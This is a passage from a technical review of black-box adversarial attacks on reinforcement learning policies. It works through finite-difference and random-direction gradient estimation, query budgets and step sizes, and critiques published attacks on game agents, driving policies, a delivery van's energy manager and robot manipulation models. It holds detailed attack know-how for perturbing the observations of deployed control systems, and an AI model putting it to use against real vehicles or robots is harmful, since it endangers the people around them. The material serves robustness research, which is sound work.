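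The attackers recorded 500 episodes of play without querying the victims, then trained a network to predict the victim's next action from its recent observations and actions. The predictions were right 93% of the time on Cartpole, 86% on Space Invaders and 97% on Pong. The attackers computed perturbations from the predictor's gradients, using the fast gradient sign method and a version that takes repeated smaller steps, and applied them to the real victim. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length.

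On Cartpole, the computed perturbations changed the action more often than noise did for all three agents, but they did not reduce the reward significantly more. The rewards on the two Atari games showed the same pattern. A perturbation of length 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail in Pong, while a length of at least 4.0 was necessary in Space Invaders. These lengths equal changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel when spread evenly over an 84 by 84 frame with pixel values from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues also tried perturbing one frame to change an action several steps later, and observed that changing the victim's path often did little harm to its score.

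These results are weaker evidence about query-based attacks, because the perturbations came from a learned predictor. A network can match a victim's actions 97% of the time and still have quite different gradients. The predictor was also trained only on ordinary play, and Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks became less effective as an episode went on, perhaps because the victim had reached states that were not in the predictor's training data.

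The number of inputs also affects how much a computed perturbation gains over random noise. In a linear function with d equally weighted inputs, moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the output about √d times as far as moving each by ε up or down at random. That factor is 2 for Cartpole's four inputs, so noise should be competitive there, but 84 for one Atari frame. If noise nearly matched the computed perturbations on Atari, either the predictor's gradients were a poor guide to the victim's or the victim was fragile enough for any perturbation of that size to break it.

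A fall in reward is evidence that an attacker's search accomplished something only if noise of the same size does clearly less. Zhang and colleagues included this comparison in their 2021 experiments, where the maximal action difference attack had white-box access to the victim's gradients. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO policies on four simulated robots.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Attacker trained over whole episodes |
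|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

On Walker2d, the maximal action difference attack cut the reward by more than a third, but noise alone caused over 90% as much loss, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. With a different Walker2d policy in the 2020 paper, the reward fell from 4,620 to 4,480 under noise and to 4,469 under the attack. On Ant, noise caused only about a tenth as much loss as the attack. The gap between noise and the attack therefore has to be measured for each task and victim.

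The noise also has to be as large as the attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws its noise uniformly between −ε and ε, as is common. Such noise has a root-mean-square size of only about 0.58ε per input, while many attacks move every input by the full ε. Choosing +ε or −ε at random for each input would be a stricter test and also needs no queries. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* sets the size correctly for Euclidean distance by scaling every random direction to a fixed length.

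### Why the largest change at each step can be the weaker attack

The last column of the table shows how much damage a per-step objective can miss. Part of the reason is that distance does not measure direction. Suppose a car is driving straight and the attacker can pull the steering equally far left or right. Both pulls have the same squared distance, so an attacker who maximises it might pull left at one step and right at the next. The car would then wobble along its lane. A smaller pull, always to the left, would take it off the road. The robots that ran the wrong way under a trained attacker likewise had to take many coordinated wrong actions.

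Knowing the true Q-values would not completely fix this, because they measure the return when the victim acts undisturbed from the next step on. Suppose the attacker can cause either of two wrong actions. One reduces the return by 1, after which the robot recovers. The other reduces it by only 0.1 but brings the robot to a ledge, where one more wrong action reduces it by 10. An attacker who looks at a single step chooses the first, although choosing the second and attacking again at the ledge would reduce the return by about 10. In the performance difference lemma, each action affects both the current term and the states at which later terms are evaluated, but a per-step attack maximises only the current term.

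*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) describes per-step attacks as a first-order approximation of the optimal attack. The paper compares the two on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses a point for every step it takes, up to 200. The victim's average score was −103.4 without an attack and −134.6 under a gradient-based per-step attack. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the episode lowered it to −163.2, or to −173.6 when they also used the victim's gradients to guide exploration.

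## Finite differences, one input at a time

An attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one input value slightly up, then slightly down, and comparing the two answers. Let L be the objective that the attacker computes from the policy's output. For a single input value x and a small step δ, Taylor's theorem gives

L(x + δ) = L(x) + δL′(x) + (δ²/2)L″(x) + (δ³/6)L‴(x) + …

L(x − δ) = L(x) − δL′(x) + (δ²/2)L″(x) − (δ³/6)L‴(x) + …

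Subtracting the second line from the first cancels L(x) and the L″ term. Dividing by 2δ then gives the central difference:

[L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] / 2δ = L′(x) + (δ²/6)L‴(x) + …

The central difference has an error of order δ², so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. The one-sided difference, [L(x + δ) − L(x)]/δ, keeps the L″ term, so its error is of order δ.

The attacker repeats this for each of the observation's d inputs while holding the others fixed, which takes 2d queries. One-sided differences take only d + 1 queries because they all share the same L(x).

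### Six queries and a changed action

Take a policy with three inputs, and let L be the score of its original action minus the best score of any other action. This is the margin M from the previous section with its sign reversed, so the attacker wants to push L below zero. Suppose that

L(s) = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃²

and that the true observation is (1, 1, 1), where L = 1.5. The attacker doesn't know this formula and can only query the policy. With δ = 0.1, the six queries give:

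| Input changed | L after +0.1 | L after −0.1 | Difference divided by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| s₂ | 1.4 | 1.6 | −1 |
| s₃ | 1.605 | 1.405 | 1 |

The estimated gradient is (2, −1, 1). It is exact because L's third derivatives are zero. A one-sided difference would have given 1.05 for the s₃ component.

With a bound of ε = 0.4, the attacker moves each input by 0.4 against the sign of its slope, to (0.6, 1.4, 0.6). L is now 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.18 = −0.02, so the policy switches to another action.

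A linear prediction gives L = 1.5 − 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 1) = −0.1. The true value is higher because the slope in s₃ shrinks as s₃ falls. At ε = 0.38, the linear prediction is −0.02 but the true value is 0.05, so the action would not change. An attacker can reduce this error by taking several smaller steps and estimating the gradient again before each one. Each new estimate requires another 2d queries.

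### Choosing the step size

A smaller δ reduces the Taylor error but magnifies any error in the answers. If each answer can be wrong by up to η, the central difference can be wrong by up to η/δ. Writing C for |L‴|/6, the total error is at most about Cδ² + η/δ, which is smallest at

δ = (η/2C)^(1/3)

With C = 1, the best step is about 0.14 for a policy that returns its scores to two decimal places (η = 0.005), and about 0.003 for scores with the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The attacker doesn't know C, so in practice has to tune δ, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) also point out in *Prior Convictions*.

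The best step size depends on which output the attacker uses. Bhagoji, He and colleagues developed the attack on image classifiers in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, and Xiao and colleagues later extended it to policies. When Bhagoji and colleagues used differences between log-probabilities on handwritten digits, steps from 0.01 down to 0.0001 worked about equally well, and smaller ones did worse. When they used the cross-entropy loss computed from the probabilities, which barely change when the classifier is confident, the best step was 1.0. The pixels in those images run from 0 to 1, so at least one query in every pair was not a valid image, and an interface that clips its input would have distorted the measurement.

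Bhagoji and colleagues also tried rounding the classifier's probabilities to two decimal places as a defence. None of their gradient-estimation attacks then succeeded more than 28% of the time, although the iterative ones had succeeded close to 100% of the time without rounding. But they kept the same step sizes, and an attacker who noticed the rounding could have tried larger ones.

Input rounding also limits how small δ can be. If the policy accepts only 8-bit images, the smallest change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. With a much smaller δ, both queries round back to the original image and the estimated slope is zero. The estimated slope is also zero when the policy's output is saturated, as when a car is already braking fully. A completely black pixel can't get any darker, so the attacker has to use a one-sided difference there.

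One-sided differences are more sensitive to the step size than two-sided ones. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (Hayes, 2018) compared the two on 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, changing all pixels at once in random directions. With steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, one-sided differences succeeded on 9.88%, 91.59% and 99.89% of images, while two-sided differences succeeded on every image at all three steps. At the smallest step, however, one-sided differences needed fewer queries than any two-sided version. The effect of step size should be milder when only one pixel value changes, because a step of 0.01 in all 268,203 values moves the image about 500 times as far.

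No step size helps if the policy returns only a discrete action, because nearly every difference is then exactly zero. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, calls gradient estimation "illogical" for models that aren't differentiable.

### Measuring only some of the pixels

One 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so a full estimate takes 14,112 queries. Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid most of them with a method they call adaptive sampling. It relies on the idea that pixels with large slopes tend to lie next to each other, because convolutional networks process an image in patches. The method has four steps:

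1. The attacker picks k pixels at random and measures the slope at each one with two queries.
2. The attacker keeps the pixels where the slope is at least θ in absolute value.
3. The attacker measures the neighbours of those pixels, skipping any already measured.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new pixels for a set number of iterations.

The attacker assigns a slope of zero to every pixel it does not measure. The paper describes the search as spreading to the "surrounding pixels", but formally defines the neighbour of pixel i as only pixel i + 1, the next one in the list and usually the pixel to the right. A search that follows this definition runs along the row from each starting pixel until it reaches a slope below θ.

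### The lemma and the error bound

Xiao and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling finds large slopes at a higher rate than random sampling, under one condition. Let P be the share of all pixels whose slope is at least θ, which is the rate at which random sampling finds them. Assume that neighbouring slopes never differ by more than β. A pixel with a slope above θ + β then always has a neighbour above θ, so only pixels between θ and θ + β can lead to a failure. Let p₁ be the probability that such a pixel's neighbour falls below θ. The lemma is:

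If p₁ < 1 − P, adaptive sampling has the higher rate.

In the proof, at least a fraction 1 − p₁ of the newly measured pixels pass the threshold in each round, and 1 − p₁ is greater than P by assumption. The proof also assumes that p₁ is the same everywhere in the image and in every round.

The condition is easy to meet. If 20% of pixels have large slopes, it only requires that more than 20% of those pixels' neighbours also have large slopes. But the lemma is about the share of queries that find a large slope, and an attacker can have a high share while missing most of the large slopes in the image.

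That gap matters for the second result, a bound on the total error. Write g for the true gradient, ĝ for the estimate, and S for the number of slopes that are at least θ. Then

Σᵢ |ĝᵢ − gᵢ| ≤ S·C·δ² + (d − S)·θ

The first term is the Taylor error on the large slopes. The second is the error from setting the small slopes to zero, which is less than θ for each. Bounding the sum of absolute errors makes sense because, if the policy is roughly linear, leaving the unmeasured pixels unchanged reduces the shift in L by ε times the sum of their absolute slopes.

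The theorem assumes that the attacker has measured every large slope, but nothing in the method ensures this. Each large slope that the attacker misses adds its full size to the error. Suppose ten neighbouring pixels in a row all have large slopes. The search finds none of them unless a random starting pixel lands among them. If one does, the search finds only that pixel and those to its right, which is 5.5 of the ten on average.

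The proof also assumes that L has derivatives of every order. The networks for the two simulated robots in these experiments use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so L has kinks. A central difference that straddles a kink returns an average of the slopes on either side, so its error need not shrink like δ². This is probably a minor problem for an attacker who only needs the sign of the derivative.

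Xiao and colleagues show the gradient for one photograph in an image classifier as evidence that large slopes cluster. Ilyas and colleagues examined classifier gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images. When they averaged each gradient within square tiles, the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original, so neighbouring slopes are similar. But the gradients were not sparse, meaning that no small set of pixels held most of the total. On images like these, setting the unmeasured slopes to zero would discard much of the gradient.

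The query counts from the driving experiment allow a rough check of the lemma's condition on an actual policy. Each pixel that passes the threshold leads to at most one new pixel, so the number measured per iteration can't increase. The search measured about 40 new pixels per iteration between iterations 10 and 20, and about 20 between iterations 40 and 100. For the number to fall that slowly, nearly 99% of the measured neighbours must have passed, which easily satisfies the condition. Such a high pass rate also suggests that the threshold was low, because it implies runs of about 100 pixels, longer than a row of the image.

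### Games, driving and simulated robots

Xiao and colleagues attacked DQN policies for Pong, the racing game Enduro and TORCS, a driving simulator with nine actions that combine steering and speed. They also attacked DDPG policies for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. At each frame, the attacker targeted the action with the lowest Q-value and estimated the gradient of a loss that falls as the policy's output approaches that action. The loss was the cross-entropy between the softmax of the Q-values and the target for the DQN policies, and the squared distance from the target action for the robots. Picking a low-value target for the robots also requires access to a critic.

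The table compares the full finite-difference attack with a white-box attack and a transfer attack, both of which use the fast gradient sign method. Observation values range from 0 to 1, and the figures are cumulative rewards.

| Task | ε | No attack | White-box | Transfer | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 11.9 |
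| TORCS | 0.10 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 |

On the two Atari games and TORCS, the estimated gradient did almost as much damage as the exact one. Doubling ε to 0.01 on the Atari games changed none of the scores. On TORCS, a fixed pattern of random noise added after the first 10 or 60 frames was harmless, leaving the reward between 582 and 604, so the direction of the perturbation mattered in that task.

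HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005 is the exception, since the finite-difference attack did less than half as much damage as the white-box attack. Poor gradient estimates are unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard version of this robot has only 17 sensor readings and a transfer attack using another network's gradients did more damage than one using the exact gradient. Differences between the attacks' objectives could explain it, as could chance, and the results have no error bars. The paper describes all of these figures as rewards over the first 500 frames, but the unattacked rewards for the two robots match the 1,000-step episode totals in the 2019 version.

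Xiao and colleagues report rewards for adaptive sampling on individual frames for only one task, TORCS. On the other four tasks, they combined adaptive sampling with reusing one perturbation over later frames.

| Iterations | Queries per frame | Share of 7,056 pixels measured | Reward, ε = 0.05 | Reward, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,230 | 9% | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| 20 | about 2,040 | 14% | 89.8 | 23.6 |
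| 40 | about 3,500 | 25% | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Full estimate | 14,112 | 100% | 11.9 | 14.9 |

With 100 iterations, the count rises to 5,900 to 6,100 queries. At the larger bound, measuring 9% of the pixels worked nearly as well as measuring all of them. At the smaller bound, 10 iterations left the car with more than a third of its reward. Forty iterations did 94% as much damage as the full estimate with a quarter of the queries, but the transfer attack did about as well without any queries.

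The attack can succeed with a quarter of the pixels even if the search misses many large slopes and the assumption behind the error bound fails. Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the inputs the correct sign and the rest random signs, and still fooled a classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images in one step of size 0.05.

Xiao and colleagues also used the sampling method to design a printed patch for a small real robot that drives around an enclosure. With the patch in front of the robot, they tested 50 viewing angles, and the robot took the attacker's chosen action 50% of the time, compared with 55% for a patch designed with exact gradients. When they mounted the patch off-centre, the rates fell to 29% to 38%, compared with 33% to 48% with exact gradients.

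### What the query count leaves out

The figure of 14,112 is 2 × 84 × 84, so it covers only one value per pixel. But according to the network descriptions in the 2019 version, the Atari policies have 4 input channels and the TORCS policy has 12. Measuring every input separately would take 56,448 queries per decision on Atari and 169,344 on TORCS.

The lower figure of 14,112 queries can still be right for a weaker attack. On Atari, it is exactly the number needed to perturb only the newest of four grey frames. On TORCS, where the 12 channels are presumably four colour frames, perturbing only the newest frame would take 42,336 queries. The attacker could reduce this to 14,112 by changing all the channels of a pixel by the same amount, since two queries then measure the sum of their slopes, but could not then raise one channel while lowering another. Bhagoji and colleagues counted every colour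 channel, which is why their much smaller CIFAR-10 images needed 6,144 queries each.

The 2019 version also remarks that finite-difference attacks "can even run faster than traditional FGSM" (the fast gradient sign method) because they avoid backpropagation. This can't be right for a single frame. Backpropagation takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the white-box attack takes about as much as three forward passes. The full estimate needs 14,112 forward passes, and the version of adaptive sampling with the fewest queries needs about 1,230, which is roughly 4,700 and 400 times as much arithmetic as the white-box attack. Running many queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The remark also conflicts with the paper's rating of these attacks as too slow for real time.

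Bhagoji and colleagues measured 0.088 seconds for 1,568 queries to a small digit classifier on a graphics processor, and 3.3 seconds for 6,144 queries to a 32-layer network. At those speeds, 14,112 queries would take 0.8 seconds on the small classifier and 7.6 seconds on the 32-layer network. The remark could be true of an attack that computes one perturbation and adds it to many later frames, since those frames need no pass through the network.

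Bhagoji and colleagues found another way to save queries, which doesn't depend on where the large slopes are. They divided the inputs into random groups of eight, changed each group together, and gave all eight the same estimated slope. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8 brightness steps out of 255, this gave:

| Estimate | Steps | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input separately | 1 | 6,144 | 86.0% |
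| Groups of eight | 1 | 768 | 66.8% |
| Every input separately | 10 | 61,440 | 100% |
| Groups of eight | 10 | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Ten rough estimates worked better than one precise estimate and together used only a quarter more queries. Each new estimate starts from the perturbed image, so it can correct earlier mistakes and follow the curvature of the loss. Xiao and colleagues did not compare their sampling method with grouping. According to *SoK*, later work on classifiers mostly looked for better random directions in which to change all the inputs at once.

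### A policy with seven inputs

An attacker doesn't need to save queries when the observation is small. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked a DQN that manages the battery of an electric delivery van. The van has a small engine that recharges the battery on long trips. The policy runs on a remote server and adjusts the expected trip length by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10. A longer expected trip makes the engine run more. The attacker intercepts the van's readings on their way to the server.

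The policy has seven inputs: travel time, distance, battery charge, fuel used, two position coordinates and the current expected trip length. A full central-difference estimate therefore takes 14 queries, about a thousandth as many as for one Atari frame. Wang and colleagues used a step of 0.0001 on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. Averaged over 52 recorded delivery trips, the attack did almost exactly as much damage as the white-box version. Transfer attacks from substitute policies did less damage, so querying the policy gave the attacker an advantage here.

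The gradient-based attacks also did more damage than random noise, including noise that moved every input by the full ε in a random direction. One attack made the van burn 2.65 litres of fuel on a trip of about 40 miles that otherwise needed none. On a 50-mile trip, an attack that changed each reading by at most 2% of its range made the policy lower the expected trip length when it should have raised it to keep the battery from running low. These are selected examples, and the attacks may not make every trip worse.

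With so few inputs, the attacker can also use the sizes of the slopes, not just their signs. Wang and colleagues tested a white-box variant that put the whole perturbation into the input with the steepest slope, moving it by 7ε. An attacker could find that input with 14 queries. This variant was the most damaging of their three in most cases, but it is also the easiest to detect, because one reading jumps while the other six stay correct.

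## Gradient estimates from random directions

Instead of changing one input at a time, an attacker can change all of them at once in a random direction and measure the slope of L along it. Let u be a vector of d random numbers, one for each input, and let g be the true gradient. Two queries give

[L(x + δu) − L(x − δu)] / 2δ ≈ u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + u_d g_d

The right-hand side is the dot product u·g, and for a linear L the two sides are equal. Multiplying this single number by u turns it into an estimate of the whole gradient:

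ĝ = (u·g) u

The first component of ĝ is u₁²g₁ + u₁u₂g₂ + … + u₁u_d g_d. If the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then u₁² averages 1 and products such as u₁u₂ average 0, so the estimate is correct on average. Standard Gaussian entries meet these conditions, as do entries set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of changing all inputs at once back to work from the 1980s.

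### Four queries instead of six

The three-input policy from the finite-difference example had L(s) = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃², a true observation of (1, 1, 1) and a gradient of (2, −1, 1). With δ = 0.1 and the direction (1, 1, 1), the two queries return 1.705 and 1.305, so the slope is 2 and the estimate is (2, 2, 2). With the direction (1, −1, 1), they return 1.905 and 1.105, so the slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4, 4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1, 3).

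The estimate has the correct sign in all three components but the wrong size in two of them. An attacker who uses only the signs, with ε = 0.4, moves the observation to (0.6, 1.4, 0.6), the same point as with finite differences, and the policy switches to another action.

This was a lucky choice of directions. There are four different ±1 directions for three inputs, since reversing a direction only swaps its two queries. The slope along (1, 1, −1) is zero, so the estimate is zero, while (1, −1, −1) gives (2, −2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the third input. Two directions drawn at random give the right sign for all three inputs in 7 of 16 cases. Averaging the estimates from all four directions gives the exact gradient.

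### The squared error

For a linear L and one direction, the squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient is

‖ĝ − g‖² = (u·g)²‖u‖² − 2(u·g)² + ‖g‖²

On average, (u·g)² equals ‖g‖², so the last two terms sum to −‖g‖² on average. With ±1 entries, ‖u‖² is always d, so the first term averages d‖g‖². The expected squared error is therefore (d − 1)‖g‖². In the example, ‖g‖² is 6 and the squared errors for the four directions are 10, 22, 6 and 10. Their average is 12, which matches the formula.

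With Gaussian entries, the length of u varies, and longer vectors tend to have larger slopes. This raises the average of the first term to (d + 2)‖g‖². Averaging over m independent directions divides the error by m, which gives

E‖ĝ − g‖² = (d + 1)‖g‖² / m

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove that (d − 1)‖g‖² is the smallest possible error for an estimate that uses one direction and is correct on average. Directions of fixed length achieve this minimum, including those with ±1 entries but not Gaussian ones. For an image, the difference between d − 1 and d + 1 is negligible. A better choice of δ doesn't help, because the error remains even when the attacker measures each slope exactly, as *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) also points out.

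Guessing a gradient of zero gives a squared error of ‖g‖². With fewer than about d directions, the random estimate has a larger error than this, but it is still useful because it points slightly towards the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two is about √(m/(m + d)).

The estimator needs the subtraction. Without it, the attacker would multiply u by L(x + δu)/δ, which is also correct on average for ±1 directions. In the example, the direction (1, 1, 1) would give 1.705/0.1 = 17.05 for every component, mostly because L is 1.5 at the starting point. For convex functions with noisy values, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d with two evaluations per step, and at least as fast as d² with one.

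The attacker can also subtract L(x) instead of L(x − δu), which gives a one-sided difference. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that with Gaussian directions this estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, on a one-step task, with L(x) as the baseline subtracted to reduce variance. The paper's own method replaces L(x) with the average of recent answers and reuses queries from earlier updates. An attacker who moves in small steps could do the same, since the earlier queries were made near the current point.

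### Why a poor estimate can still be useful

Random directions are a bad choice for estimating a gradient accurately. An attacker using Gaussian directions needs about 4d pairs of queries to reduce the typical error to half the gradient's length, while finite differences give a nearly exact answer with d pairs. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, conclude that random directions have "no theoretical or practical advantage" in standard optimisation methods such as line search. A method that uses only one random direction per step needs just two queries per step, but its steps must be about d times smaller, so it needs about d times as many steps.

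With a small query budget, random directions can shift L more than finite differences, because the bound ε lets an attacker change every input at once. Suppose that L is linear and all d slopes have the same size. With m pairs of queries, finite differences find the signs of m slopes, and changing those m inputs achieves m/d of the largest possible shift in L. Random directions give an estimated sign for every slope, and each estimate is right slightly more than half the time. Changing all the inputs by these signs achieves about 0.8√(m/d) of the largest shift, as long as m is much smaller than d. For an Atari stack of 28,224 values and 100 pairs, that is 4.8%, compared with 0.35% for finite differences. The advantage disappears as m approaches d, because finite differences find every sign when m = d.

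In ZO-SignSGD (zeroth-order sign-based stochastic gradient descent), the attacker estimates the gradient from a few random directions, moves every input by a fixed amount according to the sign of its estimated slope, and repeats from the new point. Using only the signs removes errors in size, which can be enormous, but errors in sign remain. It also discards correct information about which slopes are large, though this information is of little use to an attacker when each input has a separate bound.

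When u has ±1 entries and each update uses one direction, the estimate is a positive or negative multiple of u, so its signs are those of u or −u. The attacker tries a random change and its opposite, then moves in whichever direction did better, regardless of how much better it did.

Against image classifiers, ZO-SignSGD typically needs hundreds of queries. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), it averaged 687 to 927 queries per image on three ImageNet classifiers with ε = 0.05. It failed on 2.2% to 10.6% of images under a 10,000-query limit.

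### ZO-SignSGD against lane-changing policies

In their 2023 lane-changing study, Zhang and colleagues ran this search at every time step of a simulated highway drive. The attacker draws random directions of length 1, takes one-sided differences, multiplies them by d to correct for the short directions, and steps along the signs of the resulting gradient estimate. The objective is the sum of two losses, one for how far the policy is from the attacker's target action and one for the size of the perturbation. The search runs for up to 100 iterations per time step, although most successful perturbations took fewer than 50.

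The target action was accelerating for the DQN, and applying full throttle while turning right for the DDPG policy. Each figure in the table is the mean episode reward over 100 episodes, and the highest possible reward is 450.

| Policy and condition | DQN | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no attack | 310.58 | 232.78 |
| Original policy, attacked | 108.22 | 45.44 |
| After adversarial training, attacked | 111.08 | 62.40 |
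| After adversarial training, no attack | 149.33 | 91.22 |

The attack cut the DQN's reward by 65% and the DDPG policy's by 80%. A collision subtracts only 1 point, and accelerating normally earns a higher speed reward, so most of the DQN's loss probably came from crashes that ended the episode early. Zhang and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much the gradient estimates contributed.

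Further training on attacked observations, for 5,000 steps (DQN) and 10,000 steps (DDPG), barely helped the policies. The DQN gained 3 points under attack and lost 161 without an attack, while the DDPG policy gained 17 and lost 142. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting to the perturbed observations. Early crashes may also have left little ordinary driving in the new training data. The DQN's 3-point gain could easily be chance, since there is no measure of spread between episodes.

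The study does not state how many random directions the attacker uses per iteration, so its query count is unknown. If the attacker reuses L(x), it would make up to 200 queries per time step with one direction per iteration, or up to 2,100 with twenty.

The perturbations may also be larger than they sound. Zhang and colleagues set no hard bound and relied on the size penalty and tuning to keep each change within about 0.2. They equate this with a 10% deviation, which fits inputs that run from −1 to 1. Positions in the simulator run from −100 to 100 before scaling, so a change of 0.2 would move a neighbouring car by 20 metres, or about four car lengths. Clipping the perturbation after every step would have enforced their chosen limit.

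The printed loss for the DDPG policy can't be the one that produced these results. The text describes a distance that involves the target action, but the formula is

a · ‖action(x + δ) − action(x)‖

where δ is the perturbation and a is a weight. The target does not appear. Minimising this loss keeps the action as it was, and the best perturbation is none at all. The code presumably used the target action in place of action(x). The DQN loss has a smaller flaw. It is the absolute difference between the Q-values of the target and original actions, so it is lowest when the two are tied, not when the target is ahead. A fixed-size step will often overshoot the tie and switch the action anyway.

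Xiao and colleagues used finite differences on the TORCS driving policy in 2019, and Wang and colleagues used them on the delivery van in 2020. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe their 2023 paper as the first to apply zeroth-order attacks to deep reinforcement learning, either in general or for autonomous vehicles. It may still be the first to use ZO-SignSGD on lane changing.

### BadWAM and robot manipulation

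BadWAM, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, uses random directions on much larger inputs. It attacks three versions of world-action models, which are robot policies that also predict future images. The action-only model skips the image prediction when it runs. The joint model predicts images and actions together, and the IDM model first predicts the future and then works out actions from it.

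These victims started from a pretrained video-generation model and were trained on recorded robot actions and video with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Training took ten passes through the data for the LIBERO benchmark and five for RoboTwin. BadWAM needs only a function from images to actions, so it would run unchanged on a policy trained with rewards, though its success rates may not carry over.

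The policy plans a sequence of 32 actions, the robot carries out some of them, and the policy then plans again from new images. At each replan, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker submits the clean image and records the planned actions.
2. The attacker draws a random direction u with ±1 entries and submits the current image with 0.02u added, then with 0.02u subtracted.
3. The attacker measures how far each answer is from the clean plan and moves the perturbation by 0.02 in the better direction, clipping every value to ±0.06.
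4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until there have been eight updates, and sends the policy the best perturbation found.

The attack makes 17 queries per replan. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the bound of 0.06 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker never sees whether the robot succeeds, and maximises only the change in the planned actions. A second version, which also tries to keep the policy's predicted future images plausible, did almost as much damage.

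LIBERO has 40 simulated manipulation tasks with spoken-style instructions, and Li and colleagues ran each one 20 times. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | BadWAM | White-box reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 96.5 | not reported | 43.1 | not reported |
| Joint | 98.1 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 49.2 |
| IDM | 98.4 | 75.2 | 66.1 | 52.8 |

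The damage to the action-only model was uneven, with success at or below 25% on 17 of the 40 tasks. Failures often developed gradually. In one example, the robot began the task sensibly, then drifted, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second object.

On RoboTwin, which has 50 tasks, success rates fell much less. They dropped from 92.1% to 84.4% for the action-only model, from 93.3% to 86.0% for the joint model, and from 92.9% to 75.4% for the IDM model. RoboTwin deliberately varies its scenes widely, which may have made these policies less sensitive to changes in the image. The policies also had about ten times as many training updates.

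### How much of the fall is noise

Random noise reduced the joint model's success by 27.1 percentage points, while BadWAM reduced it by 36.6, so noise alone accounts for 74% of the fall. For the IDM model, the figures are 23.2 and 32.3 points, or 72%. BadWAM's extra damage of 9.5 and 9.1 points is too large to be chance, at about four standard errors if all the attempts are independent. But most of the failures would have happened with arbitrary image corruption, so the results do not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the failures come from targeted attacks instead. The largest fall, from 96.5% to 43.1%, has no noise comparison.

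The uniform noise was also slightly smaller than the attack's perturbation. Its root-mean-square size was 0.58ε, while the attack's eight steps of 0.02 in nearly random directions, clipped at 0.06, give about 0.65ε. A fairer baseline would take the same eight steps but choose between u and −u by coin flip rather than by query.

The same caution applies to transfer between models. Perturbations computed on the joint model reduced the IDM model's success to 70.8%, compared with 66.1% for a direct attack. Li and colleagues take the small gap between the two attacks as evidence that the models share weaknesses. But noise, which uses no model, reduced success to 75.2%, so noise alone accounts for 84% of the transferred attack's effect.

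The white-box reference, which uses exact gradients, did more than twice as much damage beyond noise as BadWAM. The reference computes one perturbation at the start of the episode, while BadWAM computes a new one at every replan, so the reference is not a true upper bound. A white-box attacker that recomputed the perturbation at every replan would probably do more damage.

### What eight directions can reveal about an image

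LIBERO's two camera views together form an image of 224 by 448 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 301,056. If the attacker averaged eight ±1 directions at a single point, the expected squared error would be 301,055/8, or about 37,600, times the squared length of the gradient. The error would typically be about 194 times as long as the gradient, and the cosine between the estimate and the true direction would be about 0.005.

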